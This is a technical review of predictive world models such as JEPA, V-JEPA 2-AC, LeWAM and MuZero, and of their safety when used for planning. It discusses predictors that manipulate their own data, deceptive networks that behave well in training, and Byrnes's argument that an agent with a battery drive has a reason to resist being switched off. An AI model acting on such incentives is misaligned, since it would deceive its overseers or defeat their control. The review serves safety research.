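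Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn these conditions into a design. Their predictor estimates the probability that statements are true. They require its training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no part of the training depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but developers may not choose between its saved versions by how well those versions' predictions turned out in the world.

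### When a model affects its own data

In practice, the data change. Robots record the results of their own movements, and new collections of internet video include clips that earlier models generated. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores by changing the data.

In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one is above 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the average squared error now, but later removes an average error equal to the other number's variance. A learner fails the test if it guesses above 0.5 to make later data easier to predict.

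Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each gradient step was still based only on the current error, but the outer process selected learners that had made their own future easier, which exposed an incentive that was already there.

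Far-sighted behavior can also arise without an outer process. In a second test, the best immediate action made the next step worse. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, was set to maximize only immediate reward, but it still settled on the far-sighted action in three of five runs because its current action was correlated with its previous one. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed users' interests faster. Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

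Developers therefore reward influence when they select video models by their error on data those models helped to produce, but not merely by retraining a model on newer clips. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about a predictor that maximises its long-term accuracy, because making the world more predictable would be a good strategy for it.

Predictions can also become self-fulfilling without any such selection. In an example from Byrnes, people secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices, buying when it forecasts a rise and doing nothing when it forecasts a fall. Its forecasts of rises then tend to come true, while its forecasts of falls often don't, so the model gradually stops forecasting falls. It has influenced prices without having any goal of doing so. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023)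 shows more generally that when forecasts affect outcomes, repeated gradient descent ends at or near a forecast that is accurate once made. This can differ from the forecast with the highest expected score, which a manipulative forecaster would choose. Byrnes suggests telling the model how people use its forecasts, so that it can learn the real cause of the rises.

### Abilities that training doesn't reward

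The last step of the safety argument, which infers that goal-directed computation is unlikely because training doesn't reward it, is the hardest to defend. Byrnes thinks that predictors will contain mesa-optimisers, because searching among ways to make a guess can improve the guess. He doesn't find this dangerous, because if the search uses a poor criterion, the model makes bad guesses until training corrects it. He wants to rule out processing that happens because of its effects outside the algorithm.

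A commenter on the essay objected that training can produce something without rewarding it. If the simplest network that predicts well has a goal in the outside world, training may find it because it is simple. Such a network could also be deceptive, behaving well during training to serve its goal. Byrnes replied that a network that can't plan in the real world should be even simpler and would predict just as well. The commenter thought such planning might add little complexity once a network can model the world and search. Neither had an experiment to settle this, and Byrnes calls his view a low-confidence hunch.

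Another worry is that a predictor may have to simulate agents. A network that forecasts a chess player's moves in detail may need to run something like the player's search. Byrnes considers whether a simulated person would try to take control of the system running the simulation, and he is mildly optimistic that designers can manage this risk. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more concerned about a predictor that forecasts another AI system's output, because the forecast could then carry out that system's aims.

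Bengio and colleagues try to put a limit on the risk:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, among those that random initialisation could produce. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because training has no signal that points towards harm. The commenter's objection applies to C, which could be large if training favours simple networks and goal-directed networks are simple. The bound doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

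### An encoder that helps set its own target

All of this assumes that the target is part of the recording, as it is in pixel reconstruction. In latent prediction, the encoder helps set the target, so training can also lower the loss by making the target easier to predict.

Latent prediction arguably rewards a primitive form of manipulation. Krueger and colleagues' learner improved its score by changing what it had to predict, and a latent model can do the same. Gradient descent didn't find this strategy in their simplest test, but it does in latent prediction without a safeguard, which causes the model's representations to collapse.

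A very small model shows why collapse isn't a plan. Suppose x and y are successive values of one feature, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The encoder multiplies its input by a weight w, and the predictor passes the latent on unchanged. The average loss is

E(wy − wx)² = 0.2w²

Its slope is 0.4w. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update multiplies w by 0.8, so w falls from 1 to about 0.11 in ten updates. The network only multiplies a number by w. It contains no representation of its loss, of what w will be later or of any alternative, so it can't be choosing an easier target. The training algorithm calculates the slope and changes the weight, so the network, like the bottle cap, is optimised without doing any optimisation itself.

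Collapse also differs from manipulation in that it doesn't involve the world outside the computer. On any given clip, a JEPA's prediction can't change its target, because the encoder computes the target separately. Only updates to the weights change the target. Byrnes discusses a similar case, a learner that has to predict its own earlier activations. He points out that it could simply predict them, and that its behavior would be more worrying only if it carried out an operation because of the targets that operation would give it next.

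Some designs make it easier to imagine a network influencing its own prediction targets. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a language model to predict its own next latent as well as the next word. Each latent draws on what the network computed for earlier words, so a computation at one word can affect the target at the next. In principle, the network could learn to keep its later latents simple. But Teoh and colleagues stop the gradient at the target, so training doesn't reward this. Having to predict real words also keeps the latents from collapsing.

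In the small model, stopping the gradient isn't enough. If the target uses a copy of w that training treats as a constant, the slope is still 0.2w, and w shrinks at half the speed. But suppose there is also a predictor that has learned to multiply the latent by 0.9, the best possible value. The slope with respect to w is then

2 × 0.9 × (0.9w − 0.9w) = 0

and the pressure to shrink disappears. This agrees with the finding of Grill and colleagues that BYOL collapses without its predictor.

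Variance penalties and SIGReg instead let the encoder change the target but remove the gain from shrinking w by keeping it near 1. The encoder can still lower the loss by storing a feature that is easier to predict, such as the wall behind the ball. The main danger of letting a model set its own target is therefore that it fails to encode something important, not that it acts to change the world.

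Letting the model set its own target weakens one formal argument. Bengio and colleagues assume a training loss that measures how far the predictor is from a single correct answer, which depends only on the data and the initial assumptions. A plain latent loss doesn't measure this, since a collapsed encoder also scores zero, so their guarantee can't carry over to JEPAs as it stands. It also doesn't carry over directly to squared pixel error, which has a fixed target but rewards predicting the average of the possible pictures instead of the right probabilities.

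If a model can influence its data, setting its own prediction target might even reduce what it gains by doing so. In the earlier example with position, texture and noise, a one-slot model that predicts the next frame's pixels stores the texture and has an error of 23.75, of which 16 comes from camera noise. Making the camera less noisy could therefore cut its error to as little as 7.75. A latent model that stores the position has already dropped the noise, so it would gain only by making the object's movement more predictable. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would matter only if training rewarded such influence.

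### Abstraction, long horizons and search

Latent prediction might also make an internal search more useful. A model that ignores details such as moving leaves can represent a possible future in far fewer numbers, so comparing ten futures takes less computation. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, this would lower f(x), the resources needed to build a search. The prediction horizon matters too. A child's current movement is a good guide to the next tenth of a second, but over the next ten seconds it helps to know where the child wants to go.

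Two results from language models give some evidence for this. Teoh and colleagues prove that their model's latents become *belief states* if both of its losses reach their ideal values. A belief state is a summary of all the past information that helps predict the future. Ordinary next-word training doesn't guarantee this, because the network can look back at earlier words whenever it needs them. Their model also did better than ordinarily trained models on tasks that require looking ahead. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains a language model to run its latents forward several steps before choosing a word, which improved its results on puzzles such as Sudoku.

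Better results on puzzles don't show that a network searches, because a good summary of the past also supports better rules of thumb. Both methods keep word prediction in training, so they test the effect of adding latent prediction, not of replacing word prediction with it. Cui and colleagues compared latent and input prediction directly, but a separate planning program tried out the action sequences, so their networks didn't have to search.

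Having to predict pixels could make a small network less likely to learn search, because the leaves use up capacity and the child's route affects few pixels. This matters less for large generators, which have capacity to spare. Their design may also favour search. A diffusion model such as Wan passes its partial result through the network 40 times, which gives it the kind of memory between steps that Hubinger and colleagues expect to help search. I-JEPA and V-JEPA, by contrast, predict the hidden regions in a single pass.

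For much ordinary video, neither loss rewards search much. Predicting a rolling ball requires simulating one future, without comparing several. Search can help a network predict either pixels or latents when the video shows someone who is searching, such as a person solving a maze. An encoder that drops unpredictable features might discard the person's choice of route, leaving the predictor with no route to search for.

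### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared goal-directed computation in matched networks, one trained on pixels and the other on latents. The Sokoban agent learned from reward, the language models predict words, and Wan has no latent-prediction counterpart trained on the same videos. Claims that one of the two losses makes a network less likely to develop goals therefore rest on argument rather than experiment.

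Existing methods would be enough for a first test. Researchers could record a skilled player solving Sokoban levels and train two identical networks on the recordings, one to predict pixels and one to predict latents. They could then use Bush and colleagues' procedure to look for future moves in the activations, and edit those activations to see whether the forecast switches to a complete alternative route. Recordings of a player who moves at random would provide a control, since searching for a solution wouldn't help to predict those moves.

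That experiment would detect search but not the pursuit of outcomes. To detect that pursuit, an experiment would have to let the forecasts affect later frames, as the guesses did in Krueger and colleagues' test, and use an outer process to select among the networks. The outer process couldn't use the networks' own training losses, because a latent model can lower its loss by making its targets easier to predict. It would have to score both kinds of network on the same external measure, such as how accurately a fixed probe locates the boxes in their forecasts.

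## Where goals enter when a predictive model is used for planning

A network that only predicts video may never develop goals, but a robot needs them. Engineers can supply them by attaching a *planner*, a program that tries out actions in the world model and picks the ones with the best predicted result. The combined system is then goal-directed even if the world model isn't. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun describes the method as specifying a target state and then using optimisation to find actions that lead to it.

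### Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from about a million hours of video with no record of anyone's actions. To control a robot arm, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. In the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), the predictor learned to estimate the next frame's latent from the frames and actions so far. Each action is seven numbers describing changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The training data didn't include the intended task or whether the arm completed it.

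To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a latent z for the current camera image and a latent z_g for the goal image.
2. The planner draws several hundred candidate action sequences at random from a bell curve.
3. For each candidate, the predictor runs forward from z and estimates the final latent.
4. The planner gives each candidate a score, called its energy: energy = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁
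5. It refits the bell curve to the candidates with the lowest energy, draws new ones and repeats this several times.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts again.

Here s is the arm's current pose, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. This way of searching is called the cross-entropy method. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains larger predictors of this kind on more robot data and still plans this way.

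V-JEPA 2-AC's weights don't specify a goal, so the same network can put a cup on a shelf or take it off, depending on the goal image it is given. The energy function also helps define the goal, because it measures exactly the differences that the latent records. For example, a planner using Delta-JEPA's latent couldn't follow a goal image that differed from the current scene only in the cube's rotation.

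Assran, Bardes and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. In one of them, they also tested Octo, a network that imitates recorded actions without planning, and a planner that used Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. Each figure comes from ten trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
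| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% | 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, people did the long-range planning in advance by supplying three goal images in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The planner switched from one image to the next after a fixed number of steps.

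Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and tried ten times as many candidates, so each of its forecasts was about 150 times faster. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting latents instead of pixels. Cosmos is itself a latent diffusion model, with 7 billion parameters, and diffusion takes many passes to produce a forecast. The planner also measured the distance to the goal in Cosmos's latent space, not in pixels.

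Dreamer instead computes its policy entirely from synthetic data that its world model generates (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*). The policy is a network that learns to choose actions with high predicted reward, and after training it acts without a search. The goal therefore enters through the reward during training and is encoded in the policy's weights. Changing the goal means retraining Dreamer with a different reward, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC only needs a new goal image.

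### LeCun's case for an explicit cost

LeCun's 2022 proposal extends this separation to a whole agent. Meta AI's summary describes six modules: perception, a world model, a cost, an actor, a short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the others for each task. The cost module outputs a single number that measures the agent's "discomfort". Part of that number is the *intrinsic cost*, which designers hard-wire and training can't change. The rest comes from a *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The actor searches for actions that keep the total low.

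In a 2024 lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the cost into a task objective and guardrail objectives. The guardrails apply to every state the plan passes through:

total cost = task(s_T) + Σₜ guardrail(sₜ)

where sₜ is the predicted state at step t and s_T is the last one. LeCun argues that such agents are steerable because they can only act by minimising these objectives, and that guardrails "can make them safe by construction". In April 2026, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, presented the same design as the basis of AMI's systems and contrasted it with language-model agents, which he describes as going straight from a state to an action.

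V-JEPA 2-AC supports the claim about steering, at least for goals that someone can photograph. It doesn't test the claim about safety, because it has no guardrails. Its energy depends only on the last predicted state, so a plan that hits someone's hand on the way can score as well as one that goes round it. A guardrail against this would have to read the hand's position from the latent, so it would miss the same things a probe misses. If the guardrail is one term in a sum, the planner will choose a plan that puts the hand at some risk whenever this lowers the task term by more than it raises the guardrail term. Designers can avoid this trade-off by making guardrails hard limits.

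### Vendrov and Byrnes on the cost module

Vendrov (2022), in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, thinks LeCun's design would make an agent much easier to interpret, because each action can be clearly explained by the world model's prediction that it would lead to a low-cost state. If people can decode the predicted states, they can also check a plan for catastrophic ones before the agent acts. Byrnes, commenting on the essay, expects interpretation to be extraordinarily hard with this design and even harder with others.

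Vendrov doubts that designers could guarantee the agent's good behaviour in advance. The agent would combine a sophisticated world model with fairly simple drives, and its safety would depend on how these modules interact. Vendrov therefore puts more weight on testing, how far ahead people let the agent plan, and how well they check its plans. Vendrov also questions whether the modules would stay distinct. If designers train them together, the world model might learn an implicit policy, and people who read its output as a pure forecast would be misled.

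Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes points out that a robot whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to stop people from refusing to recharge it. Removing hunger wouldn't help much, because an agent that has more resources and can't be switched off can more reliably achieve almost any aim, even designing a better solar cell.

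LeCun's paper also suggests social drives, such as a lower cost when nearby people are happy, but gives no details. In Byrnes's guess at how this would work, people rate video frames for signs of joy, praise or pain, and a network learns to predict the ratings. Designers then freeze the network and build it into the cost. Byrnes imagines people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the robot for keeping it running. The frozen network might give this scene an almost perfect score because nothing like it was in the training data. The critic could make similar mistakes on plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Both kinds of error are more dangerous than ordinary mistakes because the agent searches for low-cost outcomes and may find the ones that the networks score wrongly.

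Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind, but he wants researchers to find it before they build the rest of the agent. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun proposes solving the problem by trial and error in sandboxed systems, and compares designing objectives to making laws. They disagree partly about whether testing would expose a bad objective before the agent became capable of serious harm.

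### A fixed cost over changing latents

A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that LeCun's cost module seems to receive latents instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce some of the errors but would make the ratings harder to collect, because people would have to judge states they can't read. He also asked how the cost could stay fixed if the latents keep changing as the world model learns.

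Further training could change what a frozen cost rewards. In the two-variable scene with a ball and daylight, suppose the latent is the plain one, (position, brightness), and the cost is lowest when the first number is 2. The planner then has to move the ball to position 2. Because a rotation doesn't change the prediction loss, further training could turn this into the mixed latent, whose first number is (position + brightness)/√2. The planner could then minimize the cost by leaving the ball at 0 and raising the brightness to about 2.8. The forecasts would be as accurate as before, so the prediction error would not reveal the problem.

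V-JEPA 2-AC avoids the problem by freezing its encoder. A system that keeps learning could re-encode the goal image after each update, but this works only for goals that someone can photograph. Another reader suggested slowing the world model's learning enough for the cost function, the monitoring tools and human understanding to keep up. The model's higher levels might then barely change for five years at a time, which would lose much of the benefit of continued learning.

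### When reward shapes the world model

Byrnes's criticism concerns the cost and the planner more than the world model. In his comments on Vendrov's essay, he was moderately optimistic that a world model could remain "just" a world model, because designers can tailor its structure and training to prediction. He thought it was unlikely to contain a hidden *mesa-optimiser*, and that the main danger was an agent that plans as designed and chooses something terrible. Another commenter thought that values and planning could easily end up in the world model unless designers worked to prevent it.

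MuZero's world model includes the goal by design, because its latents are trained to predict rewards, returns and moves. If MuZero were given a new objective, its latents might lack the information that objective depends on. *UniZero* (2024) describes earlier visualisations in which MuZero's predicted latents for later steps didn't match those its encoder computed from the real observations.

MuZero's model also depends on how the agent behaves. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games and tested how well their models predicted the rewards that various policies would earn. The predictions got worse as a policy differed more from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero still plans well because its search favours familiar actions. At each point in the search, it tries the action with the highest value of

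Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value, π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, N(a) is how often the search has already tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c is a weight that changes slowly. An action that the policy network considers unlikely gets little attention, and these are often the actions for which the model is unreliable. The model is therefore hard to separate from the policy: a different planner could ask it about actions it had never learned to predict.

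Latent-prediction models can also build a goal into the latent space. Huang describes a variant of JEPA planning in which distance in the latent space is trained to approximate the remaining cost of reaching a goal. This makes planning easier, but the geometry of the space then reflects a judgement about which states are worth reaching as well as what the world is like.

### LeWAM's shared latent

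LeWAM, published in October 2026, trains prediction and action together. (The JEPA in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), from the same month, has the same name but is a different system.) Balestriero and colleagues use the loss

loss = (error in the next latent) + (error in the actions) + λ · SIGReg

The second term trains a policy by *flow matching*. Training mixes a recorded sequence of actions A with random noise ε and teaches the network to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the real actions. The network can then turn fresh noise into plausible actions by following this direction in small steps. The policy receives the goal image's latent, but the part that forecasts the future doesn't. The errors from both parts train their shared encoder.

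To plan, LeWAM samples actions from the policy, predicts their results, and adjusts the actions by gradient descent to bring the final latent closer to the goal. It succeeded 93.5% of the time across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, LeWAM averaged 46.2% and LeWorldModel averaged 10.9%. LeWAM also produced plans about 32 times faster.

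Most of this success seems to come from the policy. On four of the tasks, the policy alone succeeded 86.7% of the time, and planning raised this to 91.5%. On a physical robot, Balestriero and colleagues used only the policy, which succeeded in 33% of trials, compared with 39% for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method. A user can still redirect LeWAM with a new goal image, but the explicit cost, which LeCun's argument relies on, mostly refines actions the policy has proposed. A small penalty keeps the refined actions close to those proposals.

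Training on actions also changed what the latent contains. The table gives the R² of linear probes.

| Task | Recorded actions, LeWM | Recorded actions, LeWAM | Objects, LeWM | Objects, LeWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cube | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Scene | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Puzzle | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

In every task, the latent held more linearly readable information about what the demonstrator would do next. Information about objects changed less consistently and fell sharply in Puzzle. The latent therefore contains part of a policy, and that part would remain if the network's policy branch were removed. This is a mild version of what Vendrov feared, though Balestriero and colleagues added the policy openly and the probes give no evidence of hidden planning.

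The world model also works without the policy. When Balestriero and colleagues planned with the cross-entropy method instead, LeWAM succeeded 84.0% of the time on Push-T and 86.0% on Cube, compared with 92.4% and 63.8% for LeWM. Designers have a practical reason to combine the two kinds of training, because latent prediction alone can discard information a robot needs for control. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) goes further by using latent prediction to train the same network that generates the actions.

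### Plans that exploit errors

Even a simple planner can exploit a flawed model. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model estimates a score for each, where lower is better, with a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, and that estimate is too low by about 1.5 on average. With a thousand plans, the average error grows to about 3.2. A wider search therefore makes the chosen plan look better without improving it, and sometimes leads to a plan that is much worse than it looks.

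A common remedy is to keep the search close to familiar actions. MuZero does this through its policy network and LeWAM through its proposals. Assran, Bardes and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because their training data contained few larger ones. Byrnes sees some promise in this approach for advanced agents, but warns that a simple penalty on unfamiliar plans would also stop the agents from discovering anything new. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

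Replanning after each movement also limits the effect of errors. In one test of V-JEPA 2-AC, the energy was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one. An arm reaching for a point can cover the remaining distance with its next movement, but it can't undo a mistake such as tipping over a glass.

Plans can fail even when the forecasts are right, because distance in latent space may be a poor measure of progress. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested the V-JEPA 2-AC planner on harder tasks with a real robot, and it succeeded in 24 of 120 trials. In one task, the robot had to move a cup that blocked a drawer, and latent distance is a poor measure of progress during such a detour. A planner that learned from practice which subgoals it could reach succeeded in 64 trials. In some of the baselines tested in *Slot-JEPA*, latent distance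 to the goal was only weakly related to the arm's actual distance, even when it was computed from real images instead of forecasts.

These errors are harder to notice in latents, because V-JEPA 2-AC returns only a low energy when a generated video might show the gripper passing through the cup. But planning with pixels offers less protection than it seems to, because the Cosmos planner considered 800 forecasts for every action, and people could realistically check only the chosen plan.

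### What changes with pixels and what doesn't

Adding pixel reconstruction doesn't seem to change how a planner uses its model. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) trained versions of MuZero that also reconstructed observations. These versions modeled the environment more faithfully, which can help planning, but planning contributed to performance in much the same way. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) also added reconstruction, to see what MuZero's latents contained. Predictions still became less accurate further ahead, and the search corrected for some of the errors.

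The main safety problems that Byrnes describes come from the cost function and the search, so they would arise with either kind of model. An agent that plans using perfect video predictions still needs a cost function that captures what people want, and it still has a reason to avoid being switched off. Either kind of model can also be trained to predict reward. Dreamer reconstructs pixels and MuZero doesn't, but both train their latents this way.

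The prediction space affects how well a fixed cost function keeps its meaning. A cost function that reads decoded frames would still work if the latent space were rotated, because the decoder has to keep producing the same pictures. But it would need a network that recognises balls, people and danger in raw images, and Byrnes expects an agent to fool that kind of network.

The prediction space also affects which differences count as distance from the goal. Suppose the goal image shows the ball at the right-hand edge of the frame. If the planner compares pixels, most of the difference between that image and the current frame comes from the leaves, which the planner can't control. A latent that omits the leaves gives a much clearer measure of progress, but no objective computed from that latent can account for anything else it omits.
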